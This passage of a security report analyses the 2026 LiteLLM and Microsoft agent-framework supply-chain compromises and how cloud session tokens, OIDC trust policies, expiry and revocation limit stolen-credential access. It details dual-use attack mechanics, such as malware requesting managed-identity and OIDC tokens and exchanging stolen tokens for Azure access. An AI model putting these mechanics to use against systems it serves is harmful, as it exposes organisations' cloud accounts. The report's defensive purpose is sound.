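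A token with a one-hour lifetime would therefore have been useless to the attacker in the first case and still valid in the second. The attacker couldn't have stolen credentials through this release before it existed, so they tested the first ones at most about four and a half hours after stealing them, however long ago the owners had created them. A company can't assume that an eight-hour token will expire before a thief tries it.

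The attacker also moved faster than the one in March. In that campaign, Wiz saw attackers checking secrets as little as 24 hours after stealing them, according to Williams (2026) in *AI Autopsy*. That leaves a company with permanent keys some chance of reading the news and revoking them in time. In October, someone who saw Socket's first warning had at most about two and a half hours before the attacker began testing stolen keys, and many would have spent part of that time finding out whether they had installed the package.

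### An hourly token for one repository

If LiteLLM had given the agent platform a token that lasted one hour and worked in one repository, the platform would have requested a new token whenever an agent had work to submit. GitHub can issue tokens like this to an app, which is a registered program with its own permissions.

The narrower scope would have changed the attack most. If it had covered only a repository other than the one used for publishing, the attacker could not have overridden the publishing repository's protection or redirected its workflow. They had already tried and failed to make the change by the normal route.

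The attacker might still have obtained the engineers' tokens. An agent that files pull requests usually has permission to push branches, and a new branch can start CI jobs. GitHub requires an additional permission before an app can edit workflow files, but an existing workflow may run test scripts from the new branch and give them secrets. If the platform's token had covered one of the two repositories from which the attacker took secrets, a patient attacker could perhaps have collected the engineers' tokens this way.

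With two maintainers' identities, the attackers could then have tried to propose and approve a malicious change to LiteLLM's own code. That would have been riskier, because the change would have appeared in the public repository before the release. The narrow token would have made the attack much harder, but LiteLLM also needed to remove personal tokens from CI.

The one-hour limit would have done less by itself. The attacker took the owner's token on 10 October and used it again on 21 October, long after an hourly token would have expired. But the attacker also had the master key, the bootstrap secret in this arrangement, and could have returned to the platform for a fresh token every hour. Each visit would have given LiteLLM another chance to notice, but the company had already overlooked the first visit.

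Token expiry would have started to help once LiteLLM revoked the master key. The OAuth token that the attacker stole didn't depend on that key, so if the company had remembered the leak on 12 October and revoked the key, the attacker would still have had owner-level access to GitHub. If tokens had expired hourly, the same late revocation would have ended the attacker's access to the repository within an hour, provided they had not already stolen anything else.

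Limiting the master key's lifetime might also have helped. With a 90-day limit, the key would have stopped working on 25 August, 46 days before the attacker used it. But someone who found it in June could have used it in June, and a deadline would only have encouraged them to act sooner. Revoking the key on 27 May would have been much more reliable, and LiteLLM had already identified it as needing revocation.

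### Why the March hardening did not hold

In *What we are changing after October 21*, LiteLLM acknowledged that its March hardening had not prevented the second compromise. The hardening kept untrusted code in the pipeline away from the publishing credentials. Its main weakness, as LiteLLM's root-cause account shows, was that it did not protect those credentials from someone with the authority to change the pipeline, which the October attacker had.

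Trusted publishing had removed the stored PyPI token, but a legitimate release workflow can still obtain permission to upload, and the attacker controlled what that workflow built. Moving publishing to a separate repository gave better protection because the repository's approval rules blocked the first attempt to change it. Those rules failed only when the attacker used the owner's power to bypass them.

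Image signing failed for a similar reason. The malicious images came from LiteLLM's pipeline, which signed them as usual. The immutable Docker tags protected old releases, but the attacker published under a new version number.

The master key, the owner's token and the two engineers' tokens were all long-lived, but none was a publishing credential, which is what the March measures had targeted. LiteLLM also leaked the master key two months after the March attack, so even a perfect clean-up that spring would not have found it.

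### LiteLLM's changes after October

LiteLLM started by assuming that the attacker had stolen every credential it owned. It locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident the attacker had not reached. It then began revoking all tokens for its internal systems and outside suppliers, including those it had no evidence the attacker had touched. After the partial rotations at Aqua in March and at LiteLLM itself in May, this was the right choice, although it takes a lot of work.

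On 23 October the company replaced the key it used to sign Docker images. On 15 November it announced that, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3, it signs releases without a stored key. In this method, usually called keyless signing, the release job presents an OIDC token that identifies the workflow, receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes, and uses it to sign the image. The certificate names the workflow, so users can check which one produced the signature. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces instructions for checking that the signature on the 4 December release came from the release workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's publishing repository.

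Keyless signing prevents a thief from copying a signing key and using it elsewhere months later. It probably would not have exposed the October release as malicious, because the attacker changed what the genuine workflow built, and the certificate would have named the correct workflow. Users would also need to check that the workflow had taken its code from the correct repository.

LiteLLM also began distributing fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities through a private registry before publishing them. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (LiteLLM, 2026) argues that attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a public fix into an attack. LiteLLM's own history gives this concern some support. In April it disclosed a flaw in how its gateway checks API keys, and the security vendor Penligent reports that Sysdig, another security company, saw targeted attempts to exploit it about 36 hours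 after the advisory had spread widely. But users without access to the private registry remain vulnerable for longer, to a flaw that more people now know about.

The security company Trail of Bits has also examined LiteLLM's code through Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI. LiteLLM said it would publish the resulting fixes over three to four weeks, with those for the most severe flaws going to the private registry first. The fixes should make the gateway, and the provider keys in its database, harder to attack directly, but neither the March nor the October attacker got in through a flaw in the gateway's code.

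## Cloud session tokens: what expiry protects

How much a stolen session token helps an attacker like the one who compromised LiteLLM in October depends on how long the token lasts, how soon the attacker uses it, and what it permits before it expires. AWS is a useful example because it documents its session credentials in detail and a CI job can obtain them without a stored AWS key.

### From a CI job to an AWS session

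A CI job on GitHub may need to upload a finished build to AWS storage. It can give AWS an OIDC token and receive a session token in return, instead of reading a stored AWS key.

An administrator first registers GitHub in the AWS account as a trusted issuer of OIDC tokens and creates a role, which is a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. The role's trust policy lists the conditions a token must meet. This setup is done only once.

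When the job runs, it asks for an OIDC token. GitHub allows this only if the workflow file grants the `id-token: write` permission, which lets the job fetch the token but not change any resource. GitHub then signs a token containing claims, or statements about the job. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists more than 20 claims, including the repository, the branch, the workflow and the event that started the job.

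The job sends the token to AWS with the name of the role to assume and, optionally, a session length. This request needs no AWS credentials, according to AWS's reference page for the call, *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*. AWS verifies the token's signature and expiry time, then checks its issuer, audience and subject.

The issuer claim is the address of the service that signed the token. GitHub uses one address for its customers' jobs, so checking it only establishes that the token came from some job on GitHub. The audience claim identifies the service that should accept the token, here AWS's token service. Without an audience check, another company that had received a token from the job for its own purposes could use it to open an AWS session.

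The subject claim ties the token to one customer. A job on the main branch of `octo-org/octo-repo` normally has the subject `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:ref:refs/heads/main`. If the trust policy requires exactly that text, a job from another repository or branch fails the check.

If everything matches, AWS returns an access key ID, a secret key and a security token. The job must use all three together, and they expire at the same time. AWS can also record the subject in its audit log, so investigators can see which repository's job opened the session.

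### Mistakes in the trust policy

A trust policy that checks only the issuer and audience would admit jobs from any GitHub customer. According to AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*, AWS now refuses to create or update a role that trusts a recognised issuer shared by many organisations unless the role's policy also checks the claim that distinguishes those organisations.

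A policy can pass that test and still be too loose. One example in GitHub's guide uses a wildcard to accept any branch, pull request or environment in a repository. Under that policy, anyone who can push a branch and start a job from it, as the October attacker did at LiteLLM, may be able to open a cloud session.

On GitHub, an environment is a named deployment target, such as "production", which can have its own approval rules. If a job uses one, the subject names the environment and leaves out the branch. A policy that accepts "production" therefore depends on the environment's rules to keep other branches out, and GitHub recommends adding them.

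A GitHub name can also pass to a new owner. Until this year, the standard subject contained only the names of the owner and repository. GitHub (2026) warned that if a company deleted its GitHub organisation but left the AWS role in place, a new owner of the same name could match the role's old trust policy. Repositories created after 15 July 2026 also have permanent ID numbers in their subjects. Older repositories keep the previous format until someone renames them, transfers them or opts in, so many existing roles still trust a name alone.

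On 2 February, AWS (2026) added support for some of GitHub's additional claims, so the statement in GitHub's guide that AWS can't check them is out of date.

These conditions identify the job but don't inspect the code it runs. A malicious dependency inside an approved job meets all of them.

### Lifetimes at the main providers

The job in the example gets a one-hour session by default. It can request any duration from 15 minutes up to the role's maximum, which the administrator can set between one and 12 hours. Other providers use similar figures.

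| Credential | Shortest | Default | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS role session, opened with an OIDC token | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| AWS session, opened with a user's long-term key | 15 minutes | 12 hours | 36 hours |
| Google Cloud service account token | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Azure access token | 10 minutes | 60 to 90 minutes | 24 hours, or up to 28 with continuous access evaluation |
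| GitHub job token | End of the job | End of the job | 6 hours on GitHub's runners, 24 on a company's own |
| GitHub App token | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |

When a program uses one AWS role to take on another, which AWS calls role chaining, the second session can last at most one hour, according to AWS's *durationSeconds* page. Sessions that AWS issues to an ordinary user can last up to 36 hours, but those for the root owner of an account are limited to one hour.

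On Google Cloud, a service account is an identity for a program. Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for a service account* gives a maximum token lifetime of one hour, or 12 hours if an administrator adds the account to a policy that permits it. A program can also use Google's federation directly, without a service account. According to Google Cloud's *Token types*, the Google token then expires when the OIDC token the program presented does, which can be within minutes.

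Azure offers less control over token lifetimes for agents. Administrators can change the lifetime for many applications, but not for managed identities, the workload identities that Azure gives to programs running on its own machines. Agents that use managed identities get Microsoft's default lifetime.

The GitHub job token is the only one in the table that expires when the job finishes, so a two-minute job has a two-minute token. The others last for a fixed time, whether or not the program still needs them.

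### How long a stolen token works

A thief who steals a one-hour token usually has less than an hour to use it, because some of its lifetime passes before the theft and more passes before the thief first uses it.

Let T be the token's lifetime and d the delay between theft and first use, with d shorter than T. If the theft happens at a random point in the token's life, the time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to T. The token still works after the delay if more than d was left, which happens with probability (T − d)/T. In those cases, it remains valid for another (T − d)/2 on average. Multiplying these gives the mean usable time over all thefts, (T − d)²/2T.

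With a one-hour token and a 15-minute delay, the token is still usable in 45/60, or 75%, of thefts. Those thefts give the thief 22.5 minutes on average, and the mean usable time across all thefts is 45²/120, or about 17 minutes.

The table applies the same formula to other cases. Each cell gives the chance that the token still works, followed by the mean usable time. The last column uses four and a half hours, the upper limit on the October attacker's delay.

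| Lifetime | Used after 1 minute | Used after 15 minutes | Used after 4.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93%, 7 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 98%, 29 minutes | 75%, 17 minutes | 0% |
| 12 hours | Nearly 100%, 6 hours | 98%, 5 hours 45 minutes | 63%, 2 hours 21 minutes |

Shortening a session token's lifetime helps most when the thief is slow to use the token. If the thief uses it immediately, cutting the lifetime from 60 minutes to 30 reduces the mean usable time from 30 minutes to 15. If the thief takes 15 minutes to start using it, the same change reduces the mean from 17 minutes to less than four.

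The formula fits an agent that has been running for a while, but it is too optimistic for many CI jobs. A job often opens its cloud session and runs the malicious code within the same minute, so the thief gets a nearly new token. Fifteen minutes later, a one-hour token stolen this way has about 45 minutes left, not 17. The chance that a token has expired also matters less to an attacker who steals many. Of 1,000 one-hour tokens stolen at random points in their lifetimes, about 750 should still work 15 minutes later.

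### Malware that can renew

Expiry ends a thief's access only if the thief can't get a new token. If malware can renew tokens and stays on a machine for a period P, access lasts up to P + T, where T is the token lifetime, because the malware may have obtained its last token just before someone removed it.

If malware can keep requesting new tokens for a day, its owner has access for up to 25 hours with one-hour tokens, or 24 hours and 15 minutes with 15-minute tokens. Cutting the token lifetime by three quarters reduces the total by only 3%, so a company would gain far more by finding the malware sooner. The malware in Microsoft's agent package could request cloud tokens this way. A stolen refresh token has a similar effect, because the thief can use it to get new session tokens from their own machine.

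P is much shorter on a runner that GitHub discards after each job. A malicious step in a ten-minute job with a one-hour AWS session gives an attacker access for at most 70 minutes, up to 60 of them after the job ends, because the session can outlast the job. With a 15-minute session, the limit falls to 25 minutes. For a job that finishes within 15 minutes, this requires changing only one setting, so there is little reason to keep the default.

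### What a thief can finish in time

Even a 15-minute session is long compared with the time a script needs to do its work. The March LiteLLM malware, for instance, used Kubernetes tokens as soon as it found them.

Expiry doesn't recover data a thief has already copied. The European Commission lost about 92 GB of compressed data after the Trivy compromise. At one gigabit per second, an ordinary speed between cloud machines, copying that amount takes about 12 minutes. The thieves' speed is not public, but a 15-minute token could have lasted long enough to copy all of it.

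A session may also let the thief read other secrets, such as a database password in the company's secrets manager. That password keeps working after the session expires, until somebody changes it. Investigators who look only at the stolen session's permissions can miss a later intrusion that uses the password.

At worst, the thief creates a new credential that doesn't expire. In a case Wiz describes, malware in an npm package for the build tool Nx stole a developer's GitHub token. An attacker whom researchers call UNC6426 used the token to explore the victim's repositories and collect more secrets from its pipelines. The attacker then abused the trust between GitHub and AWS to obtain temporary credentials for a CI pipeline role, which had far more permissions than it needed. The attacker used that role to create another with full administrator access, which remained after the temporary credentials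 expired.

In that case, OIDC and session tokens worked as designed. The victim had not stored an AWS key for the pipeline but still lost control of the account, because the session's role could create administrators.

### Scope

A token's scope, meaning what it allows its holder to do, therefore matters as much as its lifetime. The bug-report agent from the earlier example uses its cloud session only to save logs. If its role can only add files to one log folder, someone who steals a 12-hour session can do no more than fill that folder with junk. If the role can read all the company's storage, a 15-minute session may be long enough to steal the customer database.

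Malware that remains in place can get around a short token lifetime by renewing the token. Each renewed token has the same permissions, so a narrow role still limits what the malware can do, however long it remains. A short lifetime matters more when the agent needs broad access, as a deployment job often does, because fewer permissions can be removed from its role.

When a program requests a session from AWS, it can include a session policy, which limits the session to actions that both the role and the policy allow. An agent could use this to open a separate session for each customer, with access to only that customer's files. The restriction still applies if malware steals one of these sessions, but malware that can open its own session can omit the policy and get everything the role allows. The role itself therefore needs narrow permissions, and above all it should not be able to create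 users, keys or other roles unless the job requires it.

For file storage, Google Cloud can similarly turn a broad token into one that opens only specified objects. It can also restrict who uses an AI agent's token. An agent with its own Google identity can request a token bound to its certificate, and Google accepts that token only over a connection authenticated with the certificate. Such a token is not a bearer token, so a copy is useless without the certificate's private key. Malware running inside the agent may still be able to copy that key or make calls from the agent's own machine.

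### Revocation and its delays

Revocation can in principle end access within seconds once someone notices the theft, but many session tokens do not support it. Google Cloud can revoke a token that represents a human user, but not one that represents a service account or a federated workload. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that AWS can't revoke temporary credentials before they expire. However, AWS checks their permissions each time someone uses them, so an administrator can make them useless by changing those permissions.

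The AWS console has a button that revokes a role's existing sessions by attaching a rule that denies everything to any session opened before a certain time. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the rule affects everyone who uses the role, so the company's own agents also lose access until they open new sessions. This stops a thief who holds only a copied token, but malware still on the machine can open a new session just as the agent does. The administrator has to remove the malware first or block the role completely.

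AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* also describes a more precise response, which is to deny one session without affecting the others. This requires knowing which session the thief is using, which is harder to determine from the logs if every copy of an agent opens sessions under the same name.

Revocation also takes time to reach every server. Leon measured this delay for the security company Aikido in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. He created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. In ten trials over two days, the deleted keys kept working for nearly 8 to nearly 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of the requests in one trial and 5% in another.

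Google's long-lived keys can give access to services including its Gemini models. Google tells users that a deleted key can no longer make requests, but Leon found that deleted keys could keep working for up to 23 minutes. The true maximum may be higher, because he kept his request rate low and a thief would not need to. Google closed his report as "won't fix". Leon advises treating deletion as a 30-minute operation and watching the key's traffic during that time.

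Other credentials stopped working much sooner in his tests. Google's newer type of Gemini key took about a minute and service account keys about five seconds, so the long delay is specific to one kind of key, and a large service can avoid it. For AWS, he cites research by Eduard Agavriloae, who found a delay of about four seconds, which was long enough to create new credentials with a deleted access key.

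Changes to AWS permissions also take a few seconds to spread. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* explains that during that interval, an attacker whose credentials allow them to edit permissions could in theory detect the new restriction and reverse it. Narrow scope helps here too, because a thief who can't edit permissions can't reverse the restriction.

Expiry avoids the problem because a server can check the token's expiry time against its own clock, without waiting for a deletion to reach it. If a 15-minute session token were stolen at the moment someone deleted a Google API key, the token would, in the median case, stop working before the key did.

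Microsoft extends some tokens to between 24 and 28 hours, relying on revocation to make the longer lifetime acceptable. With continuous access evaluation, a service that accepts a token receives notice of events such as a disabled account or a changed password, and rejects the token almost immediately. This works well when an administrator disables a departing employee's account, but it does less against an unnoticed theft from an agent, because nothing may prompt anyone to disable the account before the token expires.

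### How long leaked keys stay valid

Owners often don't revoke a leaked key at all. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, scans public code on GitHub and retested a set of credentials that it had found and confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% in January 2026, about four years after the leaks (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026).

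At that rate, it would take nearly eight more years for half of the remaining credentials to stop working. A GitGuardian chart shows that most credentials from newer leaks were also still valid, at 66% for 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. Owners had dealt with 23% of the most recent leaks but only 36% of those from 2022. These are different groups of credentials, but the pattern suggests that owners who don't revoke a key in the first year mostly never do.

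GitGuardian attributes this to how hard it is to replace a key. The same key may sit in build systems, container images and several repositories, and nobody is sure what will break when it stops working. Data from Shai-Hulud 2, a worm that spread through npm packages, supports this explanation. On 6,943 infected machines, GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets, and each one that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

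At least 3,760 of those secrets, or 11%, were still valid when GitGuardian tested them. This is consistent with the 64% because the 2022 set contained only credentials that had already tested as valid, while the worm's collection also included expired tokens and many secrets that GitGuardian could not check. The valid ones included 581 GitHub personal access tokens and 386 OAuth tokens, the two kinds of credential that the LiteLLM attackers used.

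Most companies are therefore choosing between a session token that expires within hours and a long-lived key that will probably still work in several years. The difference between a 15-minute and a one-hour token is small by comparison.

### What short lifetimes cost

The most visible drawback of token expiry is that long tasks fail. grossag (2024) reported on GitHub that builds lasting more than an hour had begun to lose access to the repositories they needed because their GitHub App token had expired. A maintainer confirmed that nobody could extend the token's lifetime. The build has to request a new token partway through, but a tool that reads its token once at the start may be unable to accept another.

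Tokens that last only a few minutes cause the same trouble more often. In *Token lifetime for longer running jobs when using Direct Workload Identity Federation*, lopter asked how to run Terraform, a tool that creates and changes cloud infrastructure, with Google tokens that seemed to last only five or ten minutes. Terraform records what it has built and locks that record during each change. If the token expires during a change, Terraform may have changed machines without being able to update the record or release the lock.

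An agent that works on one task for most of a day will regularly reach these limits, so its software should renew tokens automatically, as many cloud libraries do. Microsoft's *Configure token lifetime policies* says that someone may want a longer token for a script that runs for more than an hour, but that many Microsoft libraries renew tokens without a policy change.

When renewal is difficult, people tend to go back to long-lived keys. GitHub's documentation recommends a personal access token or another form of authentication for jobs that run longer than 24 hours. The expiry limit can therefore leave the longest jobs with the least protected credential. A GitHub App token that the job renews every hour would be safer, but the job needs a way to obtain each new one.

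Short lifetimes also produce more renewal traffic. A thousand agents make 24,000 renewals a day with one-hour tokens and 96,000 with 15-minute tokens. Microsoft warns that shorter lifetimes reduce performance for this reason. It gives each access token a random default lifetime between 60 and 90 minutes to spread out renewals, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in the forum thread *Lifetime Validation Expired*.

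The final drawback is dependence on the issuer. AWS rejects the exchange if it can't reach the service that verifies the OIDC token, so an outage at the issuer can stop agents whose own machines are working normally. If agents renew only when their tokens expire, an outage of length d cuts off a share d/T of them by its end, where T is the token lifetime. A 30-minute outage would stop half the agents with one-hour tokens and all those with 15-minute tokens.

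Renewing early reduces this risk. An agent that replaces its one-hour token every 30 minutes always has at least 30 minutes left, so the same outage would not interrupt it. But any token stolen from that agent would also have at least 30 minutes left, and the average time left would rise from 30 minutes to 45.

A long-lived key works without a token issuer being available. AWS can keep authenticating a long-term access key within a region indefinitely, even if the network between its regions fails. A company that can't tolerate an issuer outage might reasonably keep one such key for emergencies, if it stores the key where no agent or CI job can read it.

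## November 2026: malware in Microsoft Agent Framework that requests new tokens

On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of `agent-framework`, the main Python package for Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. The malware copied stored secrets, as the LiteLLM malware had. It also requested new access tokens from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and tried to obtain OIDC tokens from CI jobs. It could therefore steal credentials even from a company that had replaced all its stored keys with workload identities.

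### Two uploads, 33 minutes apart

The attack lasted less than an hour. Version 1.26.1 appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 at 21:08. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the company detected each within three minutes. By 21:13 the first version was gone and the second was the latest release. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the end of the exposure at roughly 21:20, while Read, writing for Wiz, found both versions unavailable by about 21:30.

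Aikido and Endor Labs both report about 190,000 downloads of the package a month. At that rate, it would have had about 200 downloads in 45 minutes across all versions. The two bad LiteLLM releases in March had more than 119,000 downloads in two and a half hours. Nobody has published a count for the bad Microsoft versions, but this was clearly a much smaller event.

The package is a metapackage, which contains little code of its own and mainly installs the framework's other parts. Microsoft said those Python packages were unaffected, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026). Agents kept working normally because the malicious versions still installed the genuine core. As in both LiteLLM attacks, the malware ran from a `.pth` file every time Python started.

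The attacker probably uploaded the files directly to PyPI. Microsoft normally releases a wheel, a source archive and a matching version of the core package together, but 1.26.1 came only as a wheel and still depended on core version 1.26.0. Read also found no tag for it in Microsoft's GitHub repository and no malicious code on the main branch. By contrast, LiteLLM's own pipeline built the malware in the October attack.

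KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) says that 1.26.1 had already been withdrawn when the attacker uploaded 1.26.2. Endor Labs' times are not precise enough to confirm that order. But the attacker could still publish half an hour after the first upload, so removing a bad release was not enough to end the attack.

### No public explanation from Microsoft

Microsoft does not appear to have named the cause. Eight days after the attack, Taylor (2026) apologised in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* for closing the framework's GitHub repository and called the closure a necessary precaution. In the post, Microsoft confirmed that someone had uploaded the two versions "without authorization" and gave no date for reopening the repository. Le Monde Informatique's article of 1 December reports the same position.

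A stolen PyPI token would explain a direct upload. An attacker had used one in May to publish malicious versions of another Microsoft package, durabletask, according to *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* by the security company SafeDep, though Read has not linked the two incidents. SafeDep's later analysis, *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026), also points to a maintainer account created the same day. If the attacker created that account, they had more than a PyPI upload token, which can only add releases. But the account could also have belonged to someone responding to the attack.

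Microsoft told The Register that it had "made some repositories private while we investigate malicious content". Closing the source repository would be surprising if only an upload token had been stolen, which suggests that Microsoft was worried about GitHub too. The Register thought someone had probably gained unauthorised access to an administrator's account on Microsoft's GitHub organisation, but KBY Technologies notes that nobody else has confirmed this.

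### Stored secrets and requested tokens

The malware's first group of targets was secrets already on the machine: environment variables, the environments of other processes, and credential files. The second version searched for more variable names associated with CI jobs, raised the limit on files from 60 to 80, and looked in the temporary folders of GitHub's runners.

The second group consisted of tokens that did not exist until the malware asked for them, or that Azure held ready for the machine. The malware made three kinds of request:

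- On Azure machines and hosted applications, it asked for managed identity tokens for 12 services. These included Azure's management service, file storage, AI services, search, and Key Vault, which stores other secrets.
- In Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for source code and CI pipelines, it asked for an OIDC token describing the current job.
- In GitHub Actions, it asked for similar OIDC tokens. Only version 1.26.2 did this.

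An agent on Azure may routinely use several of those 12 services, for example to call a model or search a company's documents. Managed identity lets it do this without a stored key, and the malware also used managed identity.

KBY Technologies, citing a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, reports that StepSecurity had not confirmed that any platform issued a token in response to the malware's requests. The security company JFrog found that the Azure DevOps request was malformed and would have failed. The malware would still have copied the job's own access token from the environment wherever a pipeline passed it to a build step. KBY mentions no similar fault in the managed identity or GitHub requests, so the safest assumption for anyone who ran the malware in those environments is that they worked.

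### Why the platform grants the request

On an Azure virtual machine, the exchange has four steps:

1. An administrator attaches a managed identity to the machine and gives it permissions, such as reading one storage account.
2. A program on the machine contacts the internal metadata service and names the Azure service it wants to use.
3. The metadata service recognises the machine and accepts the request without a password.
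4. Azure returns a signed token for the machine's identity to the program that asked.

A token request doesn't identify the package that made it. Azure identifies the machine that sent the request, and the administrator has already authorized that machine to get a token. Azure therefore treats a request from a malicious dependency as valid, just as it would one from the agent.

Azure App Service, which runs web applications, identifies the application instead. It gives the application's process an address for token requests and a secret to send with them, as environment variables. A dependency running in that process can read both.

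CI platforms work similarly. When a GitHub job has permission to request OIDC tokens, GitHub puts the address and a temporary credential for requesting them in the job's environment. GitHub checks that the credential belongs to the job, then signs the OIDC token. Every step of the job runs with the same identity, so the token's claims are true even if malware requested it.

Attestation would not solve the problem either. A platform that uses attestation verifies facts about a program before giving it an identity. This can distinguish the agent from other programs on the machine, but not from its own dependencies, because they run inside the agent's process.

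These platforms were working as designed. Microsoft (2026) made a similar distinction in April, after an attack on the JavaScript package Axios. It said that build machines that had installed the malicious versions might have been exposed, but that the attack had not compromised Azure Pipelines itself. The distinction is fair, but it means that customers can't expect the platform to fix the problem with a patch.

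### From an OIDC token to Azure access

A GitHub OIDC token doesn't give access to an Azure storage account by itself. The holder first has to exchange it for a cloud token, as on AWS. Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, handles the exchange.

Azure's equivalent of an AWS role's trust policy is called a federated credential. An administrator adds it to an application registered in Entra ID and separately grants the application permissions in Azure.

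The thief sends the stolen token to Entra ID along with the identifiers of the application and the company's Entra directory. These identifiers are not secret, and workflows often keep them in variables with AZURE in their names. The malware collected those variables. Entra ID checks the stolen token much as AWS does and, if the token matches the rule, returns an Azure access token with all the application's permissions. The stolen token matches even a strict rule if the malware ran in the approved workflow on the approved branch.

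The second version of the malware also requested a GitHub token addressed to Azure's management service. This token was probably of little use, because the management service accepts tokens from Entra ID, not from GitHub. Entra ID would also reject the token unless a trust rule named that unusual audience.

### Limiting which jobs can ask

A GitHub workflow can grant the `id-token: write` permission to all its jobs or to one. Granting it at the top of the workflow file is convenient, but lets both the test job and the deployment job request tokens. Test jobs usually install the most outside code and rarely need to log in to a cloud account.

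The permission to request a token can't be limited to one step. If a job installs dependencies in its second step and logs in to Azure in its fifth, the malware can request a token in the second. Moving the login to the end of the job therefore gives no protection, even if the malware finishes running before the login.

A safer workflow uses two jobs. The first installs the dependencies, runs the tests and builds the application, but has no permission to request OIDC tokens, so malware in that job has no token to steal. The second has that permission and deploys the finished build without installing the application's dependencies or running its code. If the trust rule also requires a GitHub environment that only the deployment job uses, accidentally letting the first job request tokens would not be enough to give malware access to Azure.

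Even with this separation, if the first job installed `agent-framework` 1.26.2 while building a container image, the image would carry the malware into production. There, the malware could request the running agent's managed identity tokens. The separation would protect the company's deployment account but not the agent's access to customer data.

Two simpler defences would have worked in November. A one-day cooldown on new packages would have blocked both versions. Restricting which destinations a job or agent can contact would have blocked the theft even after installation, because the malware sent everything to a single address on webhook.site, a public service for testing web requests. Read found that the malware had no second address and did not retry after a failure.

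### How long the tokens last

The requested tokens have very different lifetimes:

| Token | Who can request it | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Azure managed identity token | Any program on the machine, or in the hosted application | Up to about 24 hours |
| GitHub OIDC token | Any step in a job with the permission | About 5 to 10 minutes |
| Azure DevOps OIDC token | Any step holding the job's access token | Minutes |
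| Azure access token obtained with an OIDC token | Anyone holding an OIDC token that a trust rule accepts | Usually 60 to 90 minutes |

Managed identity tokens last much longer than ordinary Azure access tokens. According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure caches them for around 24 hours for each service, and customers can't force an earlier refresh. Malware that requests a token may therefore receive one issued hours before. If the request comes at a random point in the token's life, the token has 12 hours left on average.

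Suppose that a GitHub job installed version 1.26.2 at 21:10 and the malware immediately sent out an OIDC token that lasted ten minutes. The attacker would have had until 21:20 to exchange it for an Azure token, which would work until 22:50 at the latest under the default settings. An attacker who first opened the inbox at 21:30 would have found an expired OIDC token. Read describes malware that only sends OIDC tokens out, so the attacker needed to watch the inbox or have a program watch it.

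An attacker who stole a managed identity token from an Azure machine at 21:10 could have used it without an exchange, possibly until 21:10 the next day. A one-hour limit would have helped a good deal, but Azure doesn't let customers shorten these tokens' lifetime.

One of the managed identity tokens was addressed to the token exchange. If another application trusts that identity, a thief can use the token to log in as that application. If the thief exchanges the token just before the 24 hours run out, access would by default last until about 25 and a half hours after the theft. A responder who checks only what the machine's own identity can do would miss this access.

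### Responding when the stolen token was never stored

Microsoft or GitHub signs each issued token, and the token doesn't depend on the customer's stored secrets, so changing a database password or a GitHub key doesn't affect it. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) quotes SafeDep on this point: "Rotating stored secrets does not cover those."

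A responder has to remove the malware before replacing the company's secrets. If the `.pth` file remains, the next Python start can send out the new ones. Microsoft recommends rebuilding affected environments, according to Le Monde Informatique. This is safer than uninstalling the package, because Python's usual uninstall command starts Python and so runs the malware again, as JFrog found. The two versions also used different file names, so a search for the first version's files would miss those of the second.

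Rebuilding must include anything the affected jobs produced, because a clean runner doesn't help if the company keeps deploying a container image built on the evening of 17 November.

The next task is to list the identities the malware could have used. These are the managed identities attached to an Azure machine, or the applications whose trust rules accept a CI job's tokens. The list should come from the platform's settings, because searching files for leaked keys will not find these identities.

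The company can then wait for the tokens to expire or cut off the access they give. Waiting is reasonable if an identity can only write logs. Because the malware can request new tokens, the wait should be counted from the last time it could have run, not from when the package was installed. If a company installed the package at 20:40 on 17 November and shut the machine down at 09:00 the next day, a managed identity token could have worked until 09:00 on 19 November.

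A day is too long to wait for a token to expire when its identity can read customer data. Administrators can't cancel a single managed identity token in Azure, but they can remove the identity's permissions. Azure's management and storage services check role assignments on each request, so removing a role normally takes effect within minutes. Rights from group membership, and some rights in Microsoft Graph, the service for directory and office data, are written into the token and can last until it expires. Removing permissions also stops the company's own agent, so the responder may need to give a rebuilt agent a new identity.

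Deleting or narrowing a trust rule prevents further exchanges of a stolen OIDC token, but it doesn't cancel an Azure access token the thief already has. The responder also has to restrict the application's permissions or wait for the access token to expire. Reviewing the rules afterward is still worthwhile, because it may reveal a test workflow that can log in as the production deployment account.

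If a thief exchanged a GitHub token, Entra ID's sign-in log should show a login from an address that didn't belong to the job's runner. A managed identity request is harder to spot, because the malware made it from the correct machine and may have received a cached token. Responders need to look for requests from unfamiliar addresses to the services where the thief would have used the token, such as storage or Key Vault. Some of these services record individual reads only if the customer turned on detailed logging beforehand.

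The search should also cover new credentials, trust rules and role assignments, like the administrator role that UNC6426 created on AWS. If the logs show that someone read Key Vault, the company must rotate the secrets stored there as well as those on the infected machine.

### The 50 captured requests

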